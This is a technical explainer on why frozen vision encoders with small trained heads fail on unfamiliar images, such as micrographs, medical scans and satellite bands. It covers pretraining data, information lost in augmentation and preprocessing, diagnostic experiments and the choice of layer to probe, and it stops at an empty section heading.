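# Frozen vision encoders with small trained heads: why they fail on unfamiliar images

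## Frozen encoders, small heads and two kinds of unfamiliar image

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or tumor types. A segmenter assigns each pixel to a class. Many developers now build such programs in two parts. The larger part is an encoder (or backbone), a neural network that a company or laboratory has already trained on a very large image collection. It turns an image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe the image's content. The smaller part is a head, which turns those vectors into the answer for one task. The developer downloads the encoder, leaves its weights unchanged ("frozen"), and trains only the head.

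Training a small head on a frozen encoder takes little compute and works very well on everyday photographs. It can fail badly on electron micrographs or PET scans, which look nothing like the encoder's training images. It can also fail when the images in use no longer resemble the head's training images. Papers often call both problems "domain shift", although a fix for one may not help with the other.

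### From pixels to a prediction

Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), a design adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image 224 pixels on a side gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of the network's working width. In the common "Base" size (ViT-B), that width also happens to be 768. The network adds a second vector to this one to encode the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the CLS (for "class") token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image.

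The 197 vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of information from all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The last layer outputs 197 vectors. Each of the 196 patch tokens describes one part of the image in the context of the rest, and the CLS token serves as a summary of the whole image.

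The encoder f maps an image x to a feature vector z = f(x), typically the CLS token. The simplest head is a linear probe, which computes the class scores as Wz + b. Each class has a row of weights in W and a constant in b, so its score is a weighted sum of the features plus that constant. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts W and b to fit the labels of the task's images and leaves f unchanged, whereas fine-tuning also changes weights in f.

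The head is much smaller than the encoder. A linear probe from 768 features to 200 classes has 768 × 200 weights and 200 offsets, or 153,800 parameters, while a ViT-B encoder has about 86 million, some 560 times as many. Because the encoder f never changes, the developer needs to run it only once per image. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes the usual routine, which is to extract the features, save them to disk, and then fit a logistic regression to them. For quick tests, Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead solved for the linear map exactly by regularized least squares.

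The developer still has to choose which vectors the head receives. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, compared thirteen frozen encoders, using the summary vector that each encoder's makers released or, if there was none, the average of the patch tokens. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) joins the patch average and the CLS token of a CLIP encoder into one vector. Averaging is convenient, but it loses information about where things are in the image. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE-Bench*, trained heads to control two-armed robots from camera images. When they replaced DINOv2's patch tokens with the average of those tokens and retrained the same head, success on one set of kitchen tasks fell from 32.28% to 9.94%.

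Heads other than the linear probe are also common. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or two hidden layers between z and the scores, so the boundaries between classes can curve. An attention-pooling head compares every patch token with a learned query vector and uses the similarities to compute a weighted average of the tokens, so it can learn to favor the patches that matter for the task. A convolutional decoder puts the patch tokens back into their grid and enlarges it step by step into a pixel-level map, which suits segmentation. "Small" is a loose term, since the robot-control heads of Liang and colleagues had 139 to 156 million parameters, more than most of the encoders beneath them.

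### What the encoders learned from

Meta released DINOv2 in April 2023 and trained it without labels or captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Training pushes the student's output distribution pₛ toward the teacher's, pₜ, by minimizing the cross-entropy −Σ pₜ log pₛ. This objective applies to the CLS token. A second objective, applied to the patch tokens, hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions.

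*DINOv2* (2023) describes how the developers chose the training images. They gathered 1.2 billion unique images from the web and kept those close to a set of seed collections, which included the labeled photograph collection ImageNet, Google Landmarks and several sets of fine-grained categories. For a large seed collection, they typically kept the four web images nearest to each seed image. The resulting collection, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. The developers removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images, but they used ImageNet's training images as seeds, so a high ImageNet score is weak evidence of how well the encoder handles unfamiliar images. Nobody outside Meta could inspect the collection, but *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) infers from the selection method that it held very few medical images or none.

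Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) built the training set for DINOv2's successor, *DINOv3*, starting with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped the images by their DINOv2 features and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.689 billion. They then added public datasets, including ImageNet, and, as in DINOv2, images retrieved by similarity to seed collections. The training objectives are those of DINOv2 plus one that keeps the similarities among patch tokens close to those from an earlier stage of training, because patch tokens had deteriorated in long runs. The full model has 6.7 billion parameters. Most users choose a smaller model trained to imitate it, such as the 86-million-parameter ViT-B.

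CLIP-type encoders learn from captions instead. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP, reports training on 400 million image–text pairs collected from the internet using 500,000 search queries. Given N images and their N texts, training raises the similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Google's SigLIP 2 treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (*SigLIP 2*, 2025) trained it on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images, with nine tenths of the pairs from English-language pages. They also trained it to produce captions, and for the last fifth of training they added DINO-style objectives, which improve the patch tokens.

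In late 2026 DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are probably the default choices. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes them as two popular encoders with little overlap in use: SigLIP 2 mostly supplies the vision part of language models that accept images, while DINOv3 is strong on segmentation, depth and other tasks that need patch tokens. Comparisons still often include DINOv2, the original CLIP and the C-RADIO family, whose developers train one encoder to reproduce the features of several others. Researchers test many other encoders too, and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) puts linear probes on 24 frozen ones. Some well-known encoders are poor candidates for freezing, whatever the images. MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, reached only 46.8% accuracy at identifying statues in Kargın's ordinary photographs when he averaged its patch tokens, compared with 94.4% for DINOv3's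 CLS token.

### The pretraining gap and the deployment shift

The pretraining gap is the difference between the encoder's pretraining images and the images of the task. It exists before the developer has trained anything. The deployment shift is the difference between the head's training images and the images it receives in use, so it depends on where the developer got the labeled images and where the system is used.

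A clinic that trains a head on scans from its one ultrasound machine, then uses it on next month's scans from the same machine, has a pretraining gap but almost no deployment shift. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of encoders on ultrasound, includes the same kind of gap when it tests DINOv3, which was pretrained on Instagram photographs. The gap is wide in medicine. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that medical images are often gray, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional, and that the details that matter may be very fine.

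Kargın's statue test comes close to isolating a deployment shift. It uses 1,691 openly licensed photographs of 306 bronze dwarves in the Polish city of Wrocław, ordinary pictures of the kind common in web collections. The system has no trained head. It returns the statue whose reference photograph has features most similar to those of the query photograph, so the reference photographs take the place of the head's training set. In one test, Kargın withheld every reference taken by the query's photographer. DINOv2 then ranked the right statue first for 81.8% of the queries that still had a correct reference, compared with 93.1% of all queries in the ordinary test. The two figures cover different sets of queries, and withholding a photographer also leaves fewer references, so only part of the difference is due to the change of photographer.

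Pathology often involves both kinds of unfamiliar image. Suppose a hospital trains a head on its own tissue slides, using an encoder pretrained on web photographs, and a second hospital with different stains and a different scanner adopts the system. Both hospitals' slides are unfamiliar to the encoder, and the second hospital's are also unfamiliar to the head. A test on held-out slides from the first hospital can show how much the pretraining gap hurts performance, but the effect of the deployment shift appears only as a further drop at the second hospital. The usual practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test images therefore doesn't measure that further drop.

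The two problems also need different remedies. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) uses brain MRI to compare DINOv2 with MedSigLIP, an encoder pretrained on medical images and accompanying text. Switching to MedSigLIP should narrow the pretraining gap. Images from different hospitals' scanners will still differ, though better features may make the difference matter less. A head may also fail when a deployment shift brings images closer to the pretraining data, as when it is trained on pencil sketches and then used on photographs.

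### Estimating the distance from pretraining data

Meta, OpenAI and Google have not published the collections described above, so outside researchers cannot directly measure how far a new dataset is from them. Instead, they use a public stand-in, usually ImageNet. ImageNet is a reasonable substitute for DINOv2's collection, since roughly 100 million of its 142 million training images resemble ImageNet's. It is a weaker substitute for the much broader collections used to train CLIP and SigLIP 2.

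One measure is the Fréchet distance between feature distributions. Run both datasets through an encoder, and summarize each by the mean μ of its feature vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The squared distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The formula treats each cloud of features as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which real features need not follow. It also needs many images: with 768 features the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a few hundred scans cannot pin them down.

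Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which of the two datasets an image comes from. If its error rate ε on held-out images is 50%, it has found no difference; if the error is zero, the datasets are fully separable. Some researchers rescale this to 2(1 − 2ε), which runs from 0 to 2. However, the score soon reaches its maximum. A classifier can perfectly separate photographs from chest X-rays and also from electron micrographs, so the score cannot rank the two by how much they differ from photographs. The classifier may also rely on something trivial that has no bearing on the task, such as file compression or a black border.

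Both measures share a deeper weakness, because researchers usually compute them from z, the features whose quality is in question. If an encoder gives micrographs of cell membranes much the same vectors as photographs of gravel, the measured distance will be short because the encoder has missed what makes the micrographs different. The distance can also overstate the problem. Suppose every feature vector in the new dataset is shifted by the same constant c. The Fréchet distance grows, but a linear probe trained on the new images performs just as well, since replacing b with b − Wc restores every score. A probe trained earlier, on images without the offset, keeps its original b, so its scores move by Wc. The same measured distance can therefore be harmless as a pretraining gap but damaging as a deployment shift.

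Measuring with a different encoder helps only if that encoder has different blind spots. This is hard to guarantee because Meta's developers used an earlier network's features to choose DINOv2's training images, then used DINOv2's features to balance the training images for DINOv3. Comparing raw pixels avoids this problem but is even more sensitive to trivial differences.

The remaining measure requires no pretraining images. It is the gain in accuracy from fine-tuning the encoder along with the head instead of keeping the encoder frozen. A large gain suggests that the frozen features lacked something the task needed. This measure at least concerns the task itself, but it requires labels and a full training run, and the gain depends heavily on the encoder. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on the same twelve simulated robot tasks, DINOv2's success rate rose from 49.39% to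 51.61%, DINOv3's rose by 18.17 points, and that of VGGT-Ω, an encoder built for three-dimensional geometry, rose from 50.00% to 76.06%.

Both encoders learned from web photographs by similar methods, so these tasks are unlikely to lie eight times further from DINOv3's pretraining images than from DINOv2's. Some of the difference must come from how readily each network adapts at the learning rate and training length used. The measure is more trustworthy for comparing datasets under one encoder, with the head, training recipe and number of labels held fixed. Even then, a gain near zero is ambiguous, since the frozen and fine-tuned systems may be equally good or equally bad.

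## What the encoder discards before the head sees it

The head's only input is the encoder's feature vector z = f(x). Suppose two images x₁ and x₂ have different labels but f(x₁) = f(x₂). Any head g, from a linear probe to a network with a billion parameters, then gives both images the same answer and gets at least one wrong.

Two images rarely have exactly the same features, because features are long lists of decimal numbers, but nearly identical features cause similar errors. If the difference between two classes moves the feature vector z by 0.001 in some direction while image noise moves it by 1 in the same direction, a head can hardly tell the classes apart. For a numerical target y, no head can have a mean squared error below E[Var(y | z)], the variance of y among images with the same features, averaged over all images.

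### Three causes of the same error

Let the target be y = 2a + 2b, where a and b are independent properties of the image, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder passes on only a. Since a carries no information about b, the best guess for b is its mean, 0, and the best head outputs 2a. Its error is 2b, so its mean squared error is 4 × Var(b) = 4. More training images help bring the head's coefficient on a closer to 2, but the mean squared error never drops below 4.

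The same error can occur when the encoder keeps all the information but a linear head cannot recover it. Let s be a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of a and b, and let the encoder output a, s and sb. Multiplying s by sb gives b, so a head that can multiply features can compute y exactly. A linear head can only take a weighted sum of the features. Neither s nor sb is correlated with b, so the best linear head is again 2a, with an error of 4.

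A shortage of labels can also produce this error. Suppose the encoder outputs a and b among 766 irrelevant features, and all 768 are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A linear probe with the right weights makes no error, but with n < 768 labeled images, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. If training picks the smallest weights that fit, the expected error on new images is 8(1 − n/768), which is about 7 with 100 labels, 4 with 384, and 0 with 768.

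A developer who sees an error of 4 therefore can't tell whether to change the encoder, the head or the labeling budget. The answer can also depend on which of the encoder's vectors the head receives. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) drew scenes with one small target among 10 to 50 other shapes and tested whether a head could identify the target's color and shape. They froze a SigLIP encoder and changed only how the head combined the encoder's patch tokens. A head scored only if it was right on both a scene and an edited copy with a different answer. Random guessing achieves this 2.8% of the time.

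Heads scored 3.5% when given the average of the patch tokens and 3.2% when given SigLIP's own summary vector. A head that learned which tokens to weight scored 93.5%. Averaging only the tokens at the target's known location gave 99.3%, so the tokens did contain the information. Averaging all of them diluted it, because a change to M of N tokens moves the average only M/N as far as it moves those tokens. The target was 14 pixels wide, so it overlapped at most four of the 729 patches.

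### What pretraining teaches the encoder to ignore

DINO-type pretraining minimizes a cross-entropy that is smallest when the student and teacher give the same output for two altered versions of one picture. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) uses this to prove that, at the optimum, changes of color, contrast or style leave the output unchanged. Real training stops short of the optimum. The proof is also about the outputs of an extra module that developers discard after pretraining, and the features beneath that module may retain more. Information about color, contrast and style is therefore more likely to be faint in those features than absent.

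Ignoring color and brightness makes sense for photographs, where a dog in dim light is still a dog, but in fluorescence microscopy brightness can indicate how much of a molecule a cell contains. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for instruments that photograph single cells as they flow past, leaves random color changes and solarization (inverting the bright pixels) out of its augmentations because they can destroy this information. It uses the same augmentations throughout, so it doesn't measure how much the omitted ones would have hurt performance.

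Random cropping similarly encourages features that ignore scale, because the network receives small and large crops resized to the same dimensions, as *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) notes. Such features are poorly suited to tasks in which the absolute size of a cell nucleus matters. In practice, encoders remain somewhat sensitive to scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that on images at 2.0 micrometers per pixel, pathology encoders pretrained mostly at 0.5 micrometers per pixel trailed Virchow2, which was pretrained at several magnifications, by up to 12 percentage points. The encoders also differ in other ways, so magnification may not explain the whole gap.

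In *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging*, Kazimi and Sandfeld (2026) varied one augmentation at a time. They pretrained encoders from scratch with the DINOv2 method on 10,000 electron micrographs of cells, then fine-tuned the encoders to sort other electron micrographs into ten classes, such as nanowires and powders. The usual photographic augmentations gave 66.70% accuracy. Adding random vertical flips cut this to 31.32%, while adding random brightness and contrast changes instead raised it to 77.32%. Ignoring brightness helped here, probably because brightness depends heavily on the microscope's settings.

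The network pretrained with flips reached less than half the 66.59% accuracy of a network with no pretraining. This suggests that the flips disrupted pretraining more broadly than by erasing information about direction, which the network could have relearned from the labels during fine-tuning. Augmentations also interact. Adding 90° rotations to the photographic set lowered accuracy to 57.75%, yet the best result, 80.36%, came from a set that included rotations but left out horizontal flips and solarization.

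Kazimi and Sandfeld's second task gives clearer evidence. The network had to estimate a crystal's orientation from its diffraction pattern, and flipping the pattern changes the correct answer. When they replaced the photographic augmentations with ones consistent with the physics, the average error of the DINOv2-type encoder fell from 9.85° to 5.60°. The error of an MAE encoder, which isn't pretrained to match altered views, barely changed (1.86° to 1.75°). This is what we would expect if the matching objective had weakened the orientation signal.

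However, all of these encoders were fine-tuned. With the encoder frozen and a linear probe on top, the DINOv2-type encoder scored almost the same on the micrograph classes with either set of augmentations (42.96% and 43.00%). Over 90% of the variance in its features lay along a single direction in both cases, so both versions had learned little that a linear probe could use. The experiment shows that augmentations can shape what an encoder learns, but it doesn't measure how much Meta's released encoders lose on micrographs. Meta also couldn't have chosen a set that suits every task, since *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) notes that different tasks may need very different augmentations.

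### Losses before the first layer

Developers discard some information when they prepare an image for the encoder. Most pretrained encoders expect three channels. In a photograph, these are three measurements of the same visible light, but *Extending Decoupled Attention to Dense Prediction and Masked Training for Multi-Channel Images* (2026) stresses that each stain in a microscope image, or each band in a satellite image, often carries distinct information. *Sentinel2Cap* (2026) stacks three infrared bands from the Sentinel-2 satellites as if they were red, green and blue. The satellites record 13 bands, so the head can recover the other ten only to the extent that the chosen three predict them.

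In *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 classified a river as forest when given only the color image, but answered correctly when it also received the other spectral bands. This is one selected image and a full language model, so it doesn't show how often missing bands cause errors with a small head. Grayscale images have too few channels, and the usual solution is to copy the image into all three, which loses no information. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with MRI slices in *DINO-MVR*.

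Next, the standard preprocessing subtracts the average color of ImageNet photographs and divides by their standard deviation. This step is reversible, so in principle it erases nothing, but it can leave the encoder with very little contrast. For example, a dark fluorescence image might have pixel values with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. After normalization with ImageNet's red-channel figures (mean 0.485, standard deviation 0.229), the values have a mean of about −2.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the encoder receives an almost uniformly black image. A typical photograph has a standard deviation near 1 after the same step.

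A common remedy is to rescale each image by its own mean and standard deviation. This restores the contrast, but two cells with the same pattern become identical inputs even if one is twice as bright. If brightness matters to the task, the developer has to give it to the head separately.

Resizing also loses detail. Shrinking a micrograph from 1,024 to 224 pixels across reduces a four-pixel-wide membrane to less than one pixel. Turning patches into vectors can lose more. ViT-B's vectors are long enough to hold all 768 color values of a patch. The smaller ViT-S has vectors of only 384 numbers, so its first linear map must discard at least half of the directions in which patches can vary. A grayscale patch has only 256 independent values and could fit in either model's vectors, but pretraining doesn't guarantee that the network keeps them all.

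Even when the detail survives, the encoder produces only one vector per patch, and Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge that 16-pixel patches make pixel-level predictions relatively coarse. *Exemplar* (Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek, 2026) gives the example of a blood vessel three pixels wide, which fills less than a fifth of a patch. It fills most of a patch when magnified four times. More of the image's detail can then reach the features, although magnification adds no information to the image.

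The Exemplar system feeds a frozen DINOv3 both the whole image and a magnified version, and fits a linear head to a few annotated images. With eight annotated images, it averaged 0.848 across four datasets of vessels, neuronal membranes and filaments, on a score of how well the predicted center lines match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network trained from scratch on the same eight images, averaged 0.830. A frozen encoder can therefore handle thin structures. However, Exemplar's head also receives the output of edge and texture filters computed at full resolution, so magnification alone doesn't explain the result.

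*NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (2026) isolates the effect of resolution more cleanly. It adapts a convolutional DINOv3 network to trace neurons in three-dimensional scans, where the finest branches are only a few voxels (3D pixels) wide. Shrinking the input twofold instead of fourfold in the first layer raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 47.08% to 50.06%. This network was not frozen, so the gain shows that early shrinkage hurts even when the later layers can adjust.

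### Position in images that have no layout

An encoder can also add unhelpful information about a patch's position to its features. Position is informative in photographs, since sky tends to be at the top and the main subject near the middle. A polished cross-section of metal or a battery electrode often has no meaningful top or middle, so patches of the same material should have similar features wherever they appear.

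In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 electron micrographs of materials. For each image, they fitted a linear regression on about 2.5% of the patches to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its frozen features, then tested it on the remaining patches. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position.

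| Frozen encoder | R² for position on micrographs |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 (ViT-S+) | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-S) | 0.86 |
| MAE (ViT-B) | 0.79 |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 0.12 |
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels | 0.07 |

DINOv3 reached 0.98 on random noise, so its result can't come from a hidden layout in the micrographs. The figure is surprising because DINOv3 encodes position only through the relative offsets between patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues showed with a small test network that a model using such a scheme can still learn absolute position. They also found that the position signal in DINOv3 grows from layer to layer. In *AutoRASOR*, Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026) took their micrograph features from the fifth layer to avoid this signal.

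A high R² shows that position is easy to read from the features, not that it has displaced information about the material. Position causes trouble when labels are few, because a head can then fit it by accident. Pawlowsky and colleagues segmented battery micrographs from a handful of marked pixels. They changed only the encoder and kept the marks, the classifier and a set of conventional image filters the same. With DINOv2 features, the classifier failed to find some classes in the center or at the bottom of the image. With a version of DINOv2 they had fine-tuned to remove the position signal (R² of −0.06), the segmentation was much more even. They had spread very few marks across each image, which makes the problem worse, and they note that more marks placed closer together can help.

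Another remedy, which *DINO-KNN* (2026) takes from *INSID3* (2026), leaves the encoder frozen and removes positional patterns from its features. The method passes an image of random noise through the encoder and collects the patch features in a matrix F₀, with one row per patch. Because the noise has no content, the strongest patterns in F₀ should reflect position. A singular value decomposition finds these patterns as directions in feature space, and the first few become the columns of a matrix B. The method then replaces the features F of every real image with F(I − BBᵀ), which removes those directions, and rescales each feature vector to length 1. This also removes any real content along those directions. *INSID3* found no loss when matching parts of objects between photographs, but micrographs could be different. Removing positional information could do harm in tasks where position carries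 meaning, such as segmenting layered materials.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A useful check before testing the head is whether the image still contains the information needed to label it after resizing and channel selection. A specialist can try to label these prepared images, or the developer can train a small network on them from scratch. If either succeeds, the information at least reaches the encoder. If the small network fails, it may have had too few labels.

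The developer can then make four changes, one at a time, and measure accuracy on images from patients or specimens that were not in the head's training data. The last change, light adaptation, can use a method such as LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the encoder and leaves its original weights fixed.

| Change | If accuracy rises | If accuracy stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Larger head with access to all patch tokens | The information is in the tokens, and the simpler head could not read it | The information may be missing, or the larger head may need more labels |
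| More labels, same head | A shortage of labels was at least part of the problem | This head is near its limit, but another kind of head might do better |
| Earlier layer, same head | The last layer has lost the information or made it harder to read | The information may be missing from both layers, or hard to read in both |
| Light adaptation of the encoder | The information reaches the encoder, but the frozen features may have held it too, in a less readable form | The information may be missing from the input, or the adaptation may have used poor settings or too few labels |

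In the toy example, going from 384 labels to 768 removes the error only when a and b are mixed in with many irrelevant features. A head that multiplies features removes it only when the encoder outputs s and sb. If b is missing, neither change removes the error. Real problems can combine these causes, so the developer should also test whether more labels help with the larger head.

If a head succeeds on new images, the information it needed was in the features, provided it scores better than it could by guessing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, shows why this condition matters. A two-layer probe seemed to find an object's color in the models' internal activations, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the same probe scored 88% to 99% on a control task. A head's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing.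 *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares its probes of 14 frozen encoders with probes trained on shuffled labels, and warns that a score near the shuffled level shows only that this kind of probe recovered little.

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, used a frozen DINOv3 to estimate the central pressure of tropical cyclones from infrared satellite images. With a small MLP head, the error was 0.382 standard deviations of pressure for moderate storms and 0.473 for intense ones. A transformer head did better on moderate storms (0.284) but worse on intense ones (0.503). A modest convolutional network trained from scratch had an error of about 0.4 on intense storms, so the images contain a usable pressure signal.

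Yao and colleagues also found that the features of intense storms varied in far fewer directions than those of moderate storms, which suggests that different intense storms have nearly identical features. The most likely explanation is therefore that the encoder resolves the relevant information poorly, but this isn't certain. The study scaled the from-scratch network's error by a different standard deviation, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The transformer head may also have overfitted the intense storms, and a test with more labels would help to check this.

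In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear probe on a frozen CT encoder reached an AUC of 0.605 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.840 after full fine-tuning. The probe received only an average over the whole feature map, while the fine-tuned model also received an outline mask as input. Part of the gap may therefore come from the averaging or the missing mask rather than from freezing the encoder. A fairer test would give both models the mask and let the frozen encoder's head learn which locations to weight.

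## Which layer the head should read

A 12-layer encoder produces a set of vectors after every layer, but most heads receive only the last set. The encoder has to compute the earlier sets anyway, so a head can use them with almost no extra computation. They sometimes work better on unfamiliar images, usually by a few percentage points, but finding the right layer requires labeled images.

### Why the last layers specialize

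Each layer of a vision transformer, also called a block, adds an update to the vectors it receives:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + uₗ(xₗ),

where xₗ holds all the token vectors entering block l and uₗ is the computation that the block has learned. Pretraining measures the error only at the end of the network. The last vectors must therefore contain what the pretraining objective needs, and nothing rewards them for keeping the rest. Earlier vectors have to supply the later blocks with material to work on, so they tend to keep more.

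Suppose an encoder learns from class labels, and two photographs labeled "tabby cat" show one cat asleep and one running. Training lowers the error by moving their final vectors closer together. A head that later reads those vectors to recognize sleeping animals has only the remaining difference to use, while a middle layer may still separate the two photographs clearly. In the extreme form of this effect, called neural collapse, the features of each class shrink onto the class average. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* cites neural collapse as a possible reason middle layers transfer better, but notes that most of the evidence comes from networks trained for a single task.

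Accuracy usually rises over the first layers because the CLS token collects information from the patches only gradually, and early patch tokens mostly describe local colors and edges, which a linear probe can't combine into objects. The best layer to read depends on whether accuracy falls again before the last one.

### Eight reading points in every block

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues looked for that fall in a frozen ViT-B pretrained on the labeled photographs of ImageNet-21k. They fitted logistic regressions to its CLS token on 11 datasets: CIFAR-10, five corrupted versions of it, CIFAR-100, clip art, sketches, flowers and pet breeds. For the corrupted versions, they trained and tested each regression on images with the same corruption, so the results concern the pretraining gap without any deployment shift.

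They also looked inside the blocks. A block first normalizes its input vectors, uses attention to mix information between them, and adds the result to the input. It then normalizes that sum and passes it through a feedforward network, which expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies an activation function that pushes negative values toward zero, and shrinks the vector back to 768. Adding this result to the earlier sum gives the block's output, which is what probes usually receive. Each of the 12 blocks has eight points where a head can be attached, for a total of 96.

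The table gives the accuracy at each point, in percent, using whichever of the 12 layers did best.

| Reading point | Vector length | CIFAR-10 | Sketches | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First normalization | 768 | 91.94 | 32.36 | 59.75 |
| Attention output | 768 | 91.98 | 30.95 | 61.85 |
| After first addition | 768 | 92.19 | 33.32 | 60.25 |
| Second normalization | 768 | 92.20 | 33.07 | 59.95 |
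| Feedforward, expanded | 3,072 | 92.28 | 31.11 | 59.90 |
| Feedforward, after activation | 3,072 | 85.30 | 34.90 | 63.35 |
| Feedforward, shrunk | 768 | 89.98 | 28.45 | 58.00 |
| Block output | 768 | 92.07 | 32.99 | 59.80 |

The activation was the best reading point on seven datasets (the five corrupted ones, clip art and sketches), where it beat the block output by 1.0 to 3.7 points. On speckle noise, for example, it scored 63.35% against 59.80%. It was 5.0 to 6.8 points worse than the block output on CIFAR-10, flowers and pets, scoring 85.30% against 92.07% on clean CIFAR-10. The extra features a probe gets from the activation's longer vectors probably don't explain the gain on speckle noise, because the expanded vectors just before the activation are equally long and did no better than the block output there.

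These gains are small compared with the sampling error. The speckle-noise test has 2,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Accuracy was higher with the activation under all five corruptions, but the test images are altered copies of the same photographs, so the five results aren't independent.

At the block output, accuracy on flowers stayed high through the last layer, but accuracy on images with speckle noise peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. After Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on each dataset, the last layers performed best on all of them. The researchers concluded that the difference between pretraining images and task images is the main reason accuracy declines in the last layers.

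### Distance, difficulty and damage

That conclusion needs a measure of how far each dataset is from ImageNet, and they had none. They expected a larger shift to widen the gap between frozen and fine-tuned accuracy, but ranked the datasets by fine-tuned accuracy alone. Fine-tuned accuracy falls for many reasons, including classes that look alike, few training images and poor image quality. Speckle noise makes a photograph unlike those in ImageNet, but it also removes detail that no layer can restore. The noisy dataset also has 8,000 training images instead of 50,000.

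The fine-tuned results help separate these effects. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a November 2026 follow-up from much the same team, a fine-tuned ViT-B reached 99.02% on clean CIFAR-10 and 89.58% with speckle noise. Lost detail and fewer training images together lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by about 9 points, while the best block-output probe on the frozen encoder lost 32. Most of the frozen encoder's loss therefore probably comes from features poorly suited to noisy images, which supports the original conclusion. Moving the probe to the activation recovers only 3.55 points of a 30-point gap to fine-tuning.

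Results from a single supervised encoder are also limited evidence for a general rule. The follow-up tested 15 encoders from four families on 18 datasets, using the average of the patch tokens instead of the CLS token. For the 307-million-parameter models, the best reading point beat the last block's output by an average of 4.4 points for the supervised ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.8 for AIMv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked each reading point by its test accuracy.

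The choice of tokens the head reads matters as well as the layer. On speckle noise, the best reading point for ViT-B reached 70.6% with averaged patch tokens, compared with 63.35% with the CLS token in the March experiment. The two experiments may differ in other details, but a developer who searches only over layers could miss a larger gain from pooling. Pooling also complicated the kidney CT comparison described earlier.

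Across the 18 datasets, the gain from the best reading point was larger where the ordinary probes had higher average error (a rank correlation of 0.87). This error mostly reflects how hard the task is, although the follow-up treats it as a measure of how hard it is to transfer from the pretraining images. EuroSAT's satellite images have the second-lowest error, while ordinary photographs of aircraft have higher error than clip art or paintings. Datasets with high error also have more room to improve.

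The pattern can reverse when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv3, the best reading point raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 97.5% to 98.3%, which removed about a third of the errors. On RxRx1, a set of fluorescence micrographs of cells with 1,139 classes, it nearly doubled accuracy, from 5.1% to 10.0%, but removed only about a twentieth of the errors and left the classifier too inaccurate for most purposes.

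In a more controlled test, the follow-up trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 and tested them on copies corrupted at three levels of severity. As corruption increased, the gain from the best reading point grew and the best layer moved earlier. The task and the head's training images stayed the same, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the trend. However, the corrupted images were unfamiliar to both the encoder and the head, so the test doesn't isolate the pretraining gap.

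### Other reasons for the last layer to fail

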